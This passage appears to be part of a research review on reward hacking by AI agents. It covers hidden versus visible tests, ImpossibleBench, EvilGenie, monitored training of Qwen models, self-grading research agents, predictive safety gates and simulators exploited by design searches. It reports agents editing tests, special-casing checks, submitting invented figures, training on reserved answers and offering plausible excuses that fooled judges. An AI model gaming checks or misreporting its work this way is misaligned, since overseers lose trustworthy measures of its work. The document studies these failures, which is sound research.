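The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even while a program improves. An unfinished program has a small gap because it fails both sets of tests, and the gap widens whenever the visible score rises faster than the hidden one. In the experiments with world models, by contrast, Tian and colleagues saw actual success fall as the search continued.

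An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, followed agents for longer. The agents had 100 steps to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. They could see how fast a kernel ran on its own, while a hidden evaluation measured how fast a whole AI model trained with the kernel built in. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with one on the hidden evaluation by 26 percentage points after ten steps and by 58 after 100. The researchers label every visible improvement without a hidden one as reward hacking, which is again too broad. If a kernel takes up little of the total training time, a genuine improvement to it may barely change the total. But the result shows that a visible speedup late in the search was less likely to be useful.

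In the same study, the researchers sometimes had the model check its own history for signs of exploiting the benchmark. When it did this after each new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems. An agent's own review is therefore an unreliable substitute for an outside check.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

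To distinguish exploits from lack of skill, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer of a single test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

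The two benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, which consists of short contest problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of repair tasks in real software spread over many files. A language model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known correct repair still passed or that the unrepaired software passed.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions, with a report after each failure. They were instructed not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. The agents exploited the tests far less on the short contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

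The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is tampering. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to the same question on successive calls. Some exploits looked like ordinary revision. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer a setting's new name over an outdated one. It first wrote the correct fix, but after the altered test failed, it reversed the preference and said this kept the program compatible with older software. A language model checking for exploits accepted the explanation. The shop's agent made a similar mistake when it removed its special phone number routine.

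Small changes in the setup had large effects:

| Change | Impossible tasks | Effect on passes |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5: from 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instead of looser instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: from 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1: from 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: from 33% to 38% |
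| An option to stop and flag the task for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: from 54% to 9%; o3: from 49% to 12% |
| Hiding the tests | SWE-bench | Nearly all exploits disappeared |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a high rate of exploiting the tests under these instructions partly reflects the contradiction. The second-loosest instructions did not mention passing the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still exploited them more than 85% of the time. Feedback also helped with honest work, raising the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests lowered that pass rate. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored it and stopped the tampering, though agents could still write code for particular tests.

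The option to stop is the most relevant to when an agent should ask a person. In the standard setup, the instructions told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns. In the variant, an agent could end the session by flagging the task for human intervention, and GPT-5 and o3 often did. Results on the original tasks fell only slightly. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1, so developers can't assume that every model will use it.

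More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Sonnet 3.7. This is compatible with the SpecBench result that stronger models had smaller gaps, because a more skilled agent is more likely to find an honest solution if one exists, but skill can only help it find an exploit if there is none.

All the models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, so the rates do not describe current products. Some of the exploits may also be sensible in another setting, since a human programmer who finds a wrong test would normally correct it, but these agents were explicitly told not to.

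### When hidden tests add little

Hidden tests were much less useful in a study of ordinary contest problems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 difficult problems from LiveCodeBench and test files the agents could read and edit. The researchers held back a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. They also watched for changes to the test files and had language models judge the finished programs. A person reviewed the flagged cases.

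Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, because the tests rejected some correct answers or contained a mistake. So a real benchmark can contain milder versions of the artificial contradictions in ImpossibleBench. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex with GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program four times, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 three times, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. On the other 145, Codex did so once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never.

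Claude Code also submitted 30 *heuristic* solutions to those 145 problems. These work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a program might try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed guess for large ones. Twenty-four of the 30 failed the visible tests. Of the six that passed, three failed a hidden test and three passed everything.

Across the three agents and all the problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The judge did better than the hidden tests. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases. The sample contained only 12 true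 cases, and the reviewers did not check every program that the automatic methods had cleared, so the count would exclude an exploit that every automatic method missed.

SpecBench and EvilGenie used different kinds of hidden tests, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the value of such tests. EvilGenie drew its hidden tests at random from the same collection as its visible ones, so they can catch a program that has memorised the visible answers, but not a fault that the whole collection fails to test for. SpecBench used hidden tests of a different kind from its visible ones, and these exposed a different kind of fault.

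The programs also differed. A contest solution is short enough for a judge to read in full, and an answer copied from the tests stands out. A missing connection between two parts of a large database is much harder to see. *ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence for this, because the same judges detected 86% to 89% of exploits on the short contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger repairs.

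Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common setup. They found no significant trend over time across all developers, but Anthropic's newer reasoning models exploited the tests less often than its older ones. This may be partly because the set of problems was fixed. An agent that can solve a problem has less reason to exploit its tests, and the same model might still exploit tests on harder problems.

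### How agents reach a pass

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, catalogs a broader range of shortcuts. It distinguishes false passes that arise passively, because the tests are incomplete, from those an agent gets by actively seeking information or changing the tests. The finished program may not show which kind occurred. For example, an agent that copies the official repair from the internet submits correct code, but its pass is little evidence that it can make repairs itself.

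To see how common such behaviour was, the team reviewed records of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, repairing software during training. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the repair to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the repair around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
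| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a repair in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates. Only retrieving the existing solution, one of the rarest behaviours, was associated with a clearly higher rate. The team had already removed some of the easiest opportunities for shortcuts, for example by deleting later versions of the software from the project history. The lower pass rates do not show that the shortcuts failed, because agents may use them mainly on tasks they find hard, which they would have passed less often anyway.

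The team then added a monitor that reviewed the record of each training attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious steps, and updated it as the model found new shortcuts. After ordinary training, a version of Qwen-Turbo passed the tests on about 69% of tasks from three variants of SWE-bench, but the monitor flagged more than two fifths of those passes, leaving unflagged passes on 40.2% of tasks. After training with the monitor, the model passed about 61% of the tasks, and almost none of the passes were flagged, leaving unflagged passes on 60.5% of tasks.

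Someone comparing only visible pass rates would have chosen the first model. However, the same monitor supplied both part of the training signal and the final measurement, so the model trained with it may have learned to use fewer shortcuts, to use ones the monitor does not recognise, or both. Determining which would require an independent evaluator.

### Models with and without reinforcement learning

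Reinforcement learning could teach a model to look for exploits, as it did with the agent in *Gaia2*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The tasks could be solved honestly and involved several steps, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Fixed rules searched the record of each run for exploits, and a grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the results. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the visible checking program, which only tested whether the required figures and a model file existed. It then submitted invented figures with an empty file and passed the check.

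V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero used them in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). This comparison of two finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 had also been trained on example answers, unlike R1-Zero, and that training might by itself have discouraged exploits.

The exact figures also warrant some caution. The sample Thaman describes comes to about 275 scored results per model, and the breakdown lists V3 exploits in all four task families. That implies at least four exploits, or at least 1.5% of results, rather than the reported 0.6%. An error of this size would not remove the difference between the models.

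Thaman tested 13 models. Those that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including o1 and o3, had exploit rates of 6.8% to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits, although their developer also uses reinforcement learning as part of broader training. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always lead to frequent exploits.

A low exploit rate on easy tasks did not guarantee a low rate on harder ones. When Thaman made the honest solution take more work but left the opportunities for exploits unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increase for Sonnet is too small to be significant on its own, but a rise across all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

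Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a sharp rise at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data or criteria hidden from the agent. Thaman suggests that agents turned to shortcuts once they could no longer check their own work. Removing a preview may therefore also lead to exploits, because the agent loses the feedback it needs to finish the task honestly. Restricting access worked better when combined with other changes. Together, protected files, stricter output checks and explicit verification of each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed.

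### Research agents that produce their own evidence

Some agents now run whole research projects, choosing the method, evaluating the result and writing the report. Such an agent can influence the preview without changing the scoring program, because it produces the evidence used to compute the score.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 38 tasks. Each model had one session per task, with up to 40 turns or an hour. It could run a visible scorer any number of times and revise its work to reach a pass mark. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade exploits. A separate evaluator then read the full record of the session, aided by automatic checks for signs such as a changed scorer or access to reserved answers.

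The evaluator found reward hacking in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program. All 17 models reward hacked on at least three tasks. One task required a certificate of how well a model performed, and every agent that attempted it designed its own evaluation and graded itself. On another task, agents trained a text classifier on the answers reserved for testing it.

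The same models thus behaved very differently depending on what the scorer could check. A scorer can test a program by running it on new inputs, but a written claim about an experiment can look convincing without any working code behind it. The models' scores on a broad capability index had almost no correlation with how often they exploited the tasks. Instructions that forbid exploits might lower the rates, since wording strongly affected GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench. The rates also depend on the evaluator's judgement. In a later experiment where Huang and colleagues permitted exploits, some exploits passed both a review of the submitted code and an independent rerun on new data.

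The researchers also looked for when an agent first turned towards an exploit. They could identify this point in 51 of 57 recorded sessions, and the median was 71% of the way through. It comes late partly because an agent that finds a successful exploit will often submit its work soon afterwards. In 27 of the 51 sessions, the agent shifted after noticing something while working, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. In the other 24, the shift appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

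## Experiments with language-model agents that preview their actions

A coding agent can run its tests repeatedly, but an agent that sends emails or edits customer records usually has no test suite. Before it acts, it can ask a language model to predict what a tool call would do, or try the call in a sandbox copy of the system. Researchers have measured how accurate these previews are and whether agents act better or more safely with them.

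### Better tool calls, fewer completed tasks

In MCP-Cosmos, agents plan a whole series of tool calls against simulated responses. Ganapavarapu and Patel tested it on 24 tasks that required tools from two or three services. They combined two planning methods with three world models to make six kinds of agent with previews. They compared these with a baseline agent that had no preview and chose each call after reading the real response to the last one. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

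| Planner | Previews | Task fulfilment | Correct parameters | Overall score | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 46.8 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes (range of six agents) | 31.4–38.5 | 40.4–65.9 | 30.1–44.8 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 66.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes (range of six agents) | 41.6–51.0 | 43.4–62.4 | 36.0–52.1 | 1.1–7.9 |

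With the weaker planner, gpt-oss-120b, previews raised the overall score for five of the six agents. The gains came mainly from choosing suitable tools and filling in their parameters correctly. But all six fulfilled the task requirements less fully than the baseline did. With the stronger planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of the agents with previews matched the baseline's overall score.

Every real call by the agents with previews ran successfully, compared with 78% of the baseline's calls with the weaker planner and 84% with the stronger one. The agents with previews therefore avoided calls that a tool would reject, although a call can run without an error and still do nothing for the task.

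The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preview, because the baseline could change course after each real response, whereas the other agents had to carry out a fixed plan. An agent that previewed each call and also read the real responses might keep both advantages, but the experiment did not include one.

Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the benchmark undervalues previews because it ignores failed and unnecessary calls. They propose a revised score in which these count for a quarter of the total, and on it eleven of the twelve combinations with previews beat their baselines. However, half of the new component rewards an agent just for making few calls. One agent got full marks on it by averaging about one call per task, although the tasks needed tools from at least two services. Making fewer calls helps when each one costs money or carries a risk, but it doesn't make up for an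 unfinished task.

### Right replies with wrong consequences

A plan can run smoothly in the preview and still fail if the simulator predicts a tool's reply correctly but misses what the tool changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as simulators on 400 tool calls in 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system. Each model received the stored data, the tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct answers.

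The models correctly predicted the resulting state in 99% to 100% of cases when a call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five. It partly recovered for some larger updates, mostly because these repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

Many of the wrong state predictions came with a correct reply. Liu and colleagues examined four models' wrong state predictions for calls that made at least three changes. In 50% to 64% of these cases, the predicted reply matched the real one exactly, so an agent reading it would have seen no sign of a problem. One call checked a one-time login code and updated five stored values. Six of the seven models predicted the reply exactly, but all seven got the new state wrong.

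The exact scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It counts a prediction as wrong if the model misses a value it could not have known, such as the exact time the call would run. In the login example, one model got everything right except that time. The main tests also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. In other respects, the test was easier than most real previews, because the models saw the tool's code and started every prediction from a correct state. These results suggest that the 99% single-step accuracy in the survey by Li and colleagues does not extend to general-purpose models predicting complex updates.

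On calls that made five or more changes, many of the models predicted no change at all, which makes an action with many side effects look harmless. An agent that compares several plans and keeps the one with the fewest predicted side effects will therefore tend to favour plans whose side effects the model failed to predict. The previews were most accurate for calls that only read data, but an agent can usually make those calls for real without doing damage.

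### How often an agent imagines the wrong state

An agent can also act as its own simulator by predicting the result of its next action. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) measures how often such predictions are wrong. Each task is a network of steps, and every step is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The agent chooses an action and predicts the status of each step afterwards. The *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of predicted statuses that are wrong.

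The rate was 20.5% for an agent that replanned as it went along. Song and Cai got this figure from a program that imitates an agent, which they calibrated on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 17.6%.

To reduce these errors, Song and Cai added a small neural network trained on the true results of actions. Before each action, their system compares the steps that the agent expects to change with those that the network expects to change:

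agreement = (steps that both expect to change) / (steps that at least one expects to change)

If the agent predicts that steps A and B will change and the network predicts that B and C will change, the agreement is 1/3. When agreement is low, the agent has to revise its prediction or reconsider its action. The formula compares only which steps change, so if the agent predicts that a step will succeed and the network predicts that it will fail, this still counts as full agreement.

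In the live runs, this check cut the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. The check was independent in the sense the theory requires, because the network had learned from real outcomes and was unlikely to share all of the agent's mistakes. But the success rate among completed runs was 100% with or without the check. On another set of tasks, where the agent followed links through a large database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, even though about 80% of the predicted statuses were still wrong.

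When an agent sees the real state after each action and can correct a wrong expectation, as here, the hallucinated-state rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often the agent will fail.

### Sandboxes with stand-in tools

A sandbox runs code instead of predicting its result, but some of its tools may be simulated. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a sandbox for a fictional asset management firm in Hong Kong. An agent had to email quarterly updates to eligible clients while a manager kept asking it to reach more people. The sandbox's email tool logged each message and returned "success" without sending anything.

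This is a sensible way to prevent harm in an experiment, but if it were used as a preview, any mailing list would pass. In one set of 15 runs, the agent's instructions left out the eligibility rules, and it contacted ineligible people in 13 runs. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people, although only 14 were eligible. When the instructions included the rules and the manager applied the same pressure, it did so in four of 15 runs. The email tool's replies could not reveal any of these breaches.

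Voroshilov compared the log with the firm's records. Even without pressure from the manager, about a tenth of the recipients failed this comparison because a duplicate record contradicted the one the agent had used. A preview that looked up each recipient only once could miss such conflicts.

### A predictor that can block an action

The most detailed experiment on previewing individual actions is in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether predicting an action's consequences keeps agents from breaking safety rules. The predictor is a language model, by default the same one that runs the agent. It receives the situation so far, the proposed action and the safety rules. It returns a verdict on whether the action is risky, a list of the rules it would break and an explanation. Often it also gives a risk score and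 suggests a safer action.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictor. In the second, it could consult the predictor whenever it wanted and was free to ignore the predictions. The third added a gate that automatically checked eligible actions and blocked those whose predicted risk was too high. After a block, the agent received the feedback and proposed another action, which the gate also checked, so the agent previewed and revised one action at a time.

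Four agents worked in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office workflows that limit which tools and files an agent may use and what it may disclose. IS-Bench has household tasks with physical hazards. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the results with no predictor, with an optional predictor and with the gate.

| Agent | Office safety score | Office completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
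|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

In the office tasks, the gate made all four agents safer, but three of them completed less of their work. In the household tasks, it helped Gemini considerably but lowered GLM's rate of safe completion by seven percentage points. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without a predictor in the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

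Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. The predictions cannot have caused this drop, which may have come from chance or from the mention of an extra tool in the agent's instructions. GLM's seven-point loss is only slightly larger.

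The fall in Qwen's office safety score with an optional predictor is more convincing. The score fell by 3.4 points when the predictor was Qwen itself, by 5.9 when it was Gemini and by 4.8 when it was a DeepSeek model.

### How agents respond to a prediction

When the predictor was optional, the agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of the office runs. They changed the proposed action after about nine in ten consultations, but unsafe actions became safe at a recorded rate of only 0% to 20%. A change of plan after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the new plan is safer.

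Some agents took a prediction of no risk as permission to go ahead. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it, because a formal filing is irreversible. The predictor found no violation, noting that the report contained no sensitive personal details, and the agent filed it unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of a rule about access to related cases. In a similar run, an agent took a risk score of zero as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for filing a dispute.

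Such trust would be reasonable if the predictor rarely missed a risk. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that some had high overall accuracy but missed many risky actions. This can happen because most actions are safe. If only 5% are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

Several predictors also detected a much smaller share of risks when they had to look beyond the next action, partly because they then had to predict what the agent would do as well as how the environment would respond. In a long plan, finding no risk in the first action is only weak evidence that the later actions are safe.

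### Replacing predictions with real execution

The researchers altered the gate's feedback to test whether agents used the content of the predictions. In four variants, they removed, garbled or replaced the explanation but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's office safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

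Zhao and colleagues describe this as a safety gain that persists when predictions are corrupted. But the verdict was intact, so the gate could still block actions that the predictor flagged as risky. The result suggests that a gate can prevent breaches without an explanation, but that an agent needs one to find an acceptable way to finish the task.

A fifth variant reversed the verdict as well, so the gate tended to block safe actions and admit risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can barely act breaks few rules, so a high safety score means little when the agent completes few tasks.

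The researchers then replaced the predictor with real execution but kept the gate and the revision loop. A sandbox copied the current state, ran the proposed action on the copy and checked the result against the safety rules.

| Agent | Safety: predicted evidence | Safety: executed evidence | Completion: predicted evidence | Completion: executed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
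| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Executed evidence made Gemini about ten points safer but hardly changed the safety of the other two. All three still broke rules. The sandbox showed the immediate result of one action, and its checks covered only some of the ways an agent can do harm. A breach could still occur if the checks omitted a rule, the gate did not check that type of action, or several acceptable actions added up to a breach, as when two harmless disclosures together identify a person.

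### Selection or bad advice?

One recorded run looks like selection by the loop. A household agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. It then proposed pouring again.

The hazard had not changed, but this time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. Its rationale was that pouring was the core of the task and that the agent could manage the danger by placing the mug carefully. The gate allowed the action, and the agent failed both the safety check and the task. A blocked action can therefore pass when the agent resubmits it because the predictor's assessment has changed, even if the danger is the same.

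One run is not enough to tell how often this happens, and much of the other evidence suggests bad advice or misplaced trust. Qwen's office safety fell when the predictor was optional, a setup in which no gate filtered its actions. An agent could keep consulting the predictor until it got a reassuring answer, which would also be a form of selection, but in the recorded examples agents went ahead after one such answer.

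With the gate in place, either cause could explain GLM's loss in the household tasks. Zhao and colleagues never varied the number of revisions, so their experiment cannot separate the two. One could separate them by comparing actions that the gate admitted at the first proposal with actions it admitted after several revisions. If the loop selects for the predictor's mistakes, the late admissions should be unsafe more often, provided the tasks are equally difficult.

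### Exact previews that agents use badly

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try an action in a clone of their environment and see the true result. Because this preview was exact, inaccurate predictions could not explain any drop in the agents' performance.

Nine models that process both text and images attempted four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling into a hole, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models could use the preview at any point.

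| Model | Runs with at least one preview | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

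Access to the preview lowered the average success of six models by four to eight percentage points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only slightly. GPT-5 gained most on the grid, where its success rose from 77% to 89%, possibly because a single wrong step there can end the attempt. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to preview their actions before executing them, average success fell on all four tasks compared with no preview.

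The researchers had GPT-4o classify the reasons for the harm, so the classification is uncertain. The most common reasons it identified included agents repeating the same actions or replanning without making progress. The procedure may have contributed, because each preview used one of a limited number of steps, as a real action did. An agent that previewed too much could run out of steps before it finished.

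Qian and colleagues also found that many agents used previews to confirm a single guess, particularly when answering questions about images. For those questions, a video generator produced the previews instead of an exact clone. An agent that guessed wrong could generate a plausible scene from its guess that reinforced the error. The researchers recommend simulating several possible answers and comparing each result with what the agent has observed.

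The study tested models up to GPT-5 but not Claude or Gemini, so newer agents may use previews better. Still, an exact preview is useful only if the agent chooses well when to run it and when to stop.

### The number of previews

Qian and colleagues found that runs with more previews succeeded less often. This does not show that the extra previews caused the failures, because the agents decided how many to run and probably ran more when a task was difficult or when they were already confused. To measure the effect of additional previews, an experimenter has to set the limit on previews.

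None of these studies varied the number of previews an agent was allowed and measured the results of its real actions. Such an experiment could give the same agents the same tasks with limits of 1, 3, 10 and 30 previews, then use a separate environment to execute every plan that passed and record the share of false passes at each limit. Stroebl and colleagues did something similar for short programs written without feedback, as did Tian and colleagues for numerical planners with learned world models. In both cases, extra attempts sometimes did more harm than good.

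With language-model agents, the experiment would need both an exact preview and a faulty one. If real success fell as the revision limit rose even with the exact preview, the agents would be using previews badly. If it fell only with the faulty preview, and the share of false passes rose, the more likely cause would be that the loop was selecting plans that passed because of the preview's errors.

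## Case reports: design searches and frontier agents that beat their evaluators

The experiments described so far were designed to study previews or the agents that use them. Many other accounts of false passes come from researchers who wanted something else, such as a better solar panel, and noticed that their search had exploited the program that scored its results. These case reports have no control groups, but they often describe the fault, the repair and what the search did next.

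### Solar panels that floated

A flat solar panel collects little energy when the sun is low because the light strikes it at a shallow angle. At seven in the morning on the summer solstice in Boston, for example, a flat rooftop panel captures only about a third of the available direct sunlight. Panels arranged in three dimensions can face the sun for more of the day, but they also shade one another. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to look for better arrangements.

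The preview was an optics simulator from a 2012 study of three-dimensional panels. It calculates the sun's position every six minutes from sunrise to sunset on a single June day. It traces a line from the centre of each small piece of panel towards the sun and checks whether another panel blocks it. It then works out how much light the piece absorbs, follows the reflected light through one bounce, and adds up the energy for the day. Antigravity, a Google coding agent, reproduced the study's main results and found several small errors in the code, which the researchers corrected before the search began.

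At each step of the search, a language model received a program that generates a design, along with the design's score, and wrote a modified version of the program. The simulator then scored the new design. The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but several of their panels floated unsupported near the top of the permitted space. At some angles, light passed beneath these panels, which raised the total collected. The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so the missing supports did not lower the score.

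Antigravity proposed a check to exclude such designs. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves to every panel that shares a corner with one already reached. A design with any unreached panel receives a heavy penalty. This rules out floating panels but does not test strength, so a large roof attached at a single corner would still pass.

After this patch, the search again found high-scoring designs, now made of slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The top panel in a real stack would shade those beneath it, but these gaps were too small for the simulator's limited-precision arithmetic to register the upper panel as an obstacle. Several panels could therefore collect the same sunlight. Unlike gravity, which the simulator had left out, shadows were modelled and worked for ordinary designs. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping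 panels. They also enforced the boundary of the permitted space, because some designs had escaped shadows by extending beyond it.

### Patching the simulator and searching again

Brenner and colleagues turned these repairs into a routine. After each search, Antigravity and a human expert examined the best designs for violations of physics. Antigravity then rewrote part of the simulator or added a constraint, and the search started again. Once they had removed the exploits they knew of, the researchers ran searches with three different limits on panel area:

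| Design | Panel area relative to a flat panel | Simulated energy relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| High Table: east and west walls with a flat roof | up to 3 times | 1.99 times |
| Open cube, a human design from the 2012 study | 5 times | 2.24 times |
| Cavity open to the south, with a central divider | up to 5 times | 2.30 times |
| Tilted Waffle, a dense grid of partitions | up to 20 times | 2.29 times |

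The High Table produced 89% of the open cube's energy with 40% less panel. The cavity beat the cube by only 2.9%, so an undiscovered fault worth three percentage points could account for its whole advantage.

The Tilted Waffle scored slightly lower than the cavity despite a much looser area limit, and Brenner and colleagues suggest that self-shading physically limits how well dense structures can perform. But the looser area limit seems to allow the cavity as well. If so, the lower score shows only that this search missed a better design. The Waffle's partitions are also just 1.75 millimetres apart, not much wider than the gaps where the ray tracer had failed, so its simulated shadows should be checked independently.

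Nobody built any of these designs. The yields come from a simulator that covers direct sunlight on one summer day and leaves out some electrical losses. Some of the Waffle's partitions tilt by exactly 19 degrees, the angle between the noon sun and the vertical in Boston on that day. In late December, that angle is about 66 degrees. The researchers chose a single day for illustration, but the search fitted the design to it. Designing for year-round power would require a different test.

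The patching routine is also a kind of preview loop, which ends when the reviewers no longer see anything impossible. Floating panels are obvious in a picture and a fourfold gain is suspicious, but reviewers get no such warning of a fault that makes a sensible-looking design appear 3% better. The ray tracer's fault had presumably been there from the start, but it was discovered only after the first patch removed an easier way to score well.

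*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, recounts a similar sequence. Researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The playing area had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving, but the agents found other faults. Seekers learned to "surf" to the hiders' shelter on top of a box, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. Hiders learned to push ramps out through a corner of the outer wall so that the seekers could no longer use them.

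### Scores that a protected evaluator got wrong

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify a program to raise its score, the search cannot edit its evaluator. Exploits were still common in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months.

One user reported that a program had created its own type of list and redefined how its length was calculated. If the task were to find as many points as possible that satisfy some condition, and the evaluator counted them by the list's length, such a program could return ten points and be credited with a thousand. This is tampering because the program falsifies the count used for scoring, even though it leaves the scorer's code unchanged.

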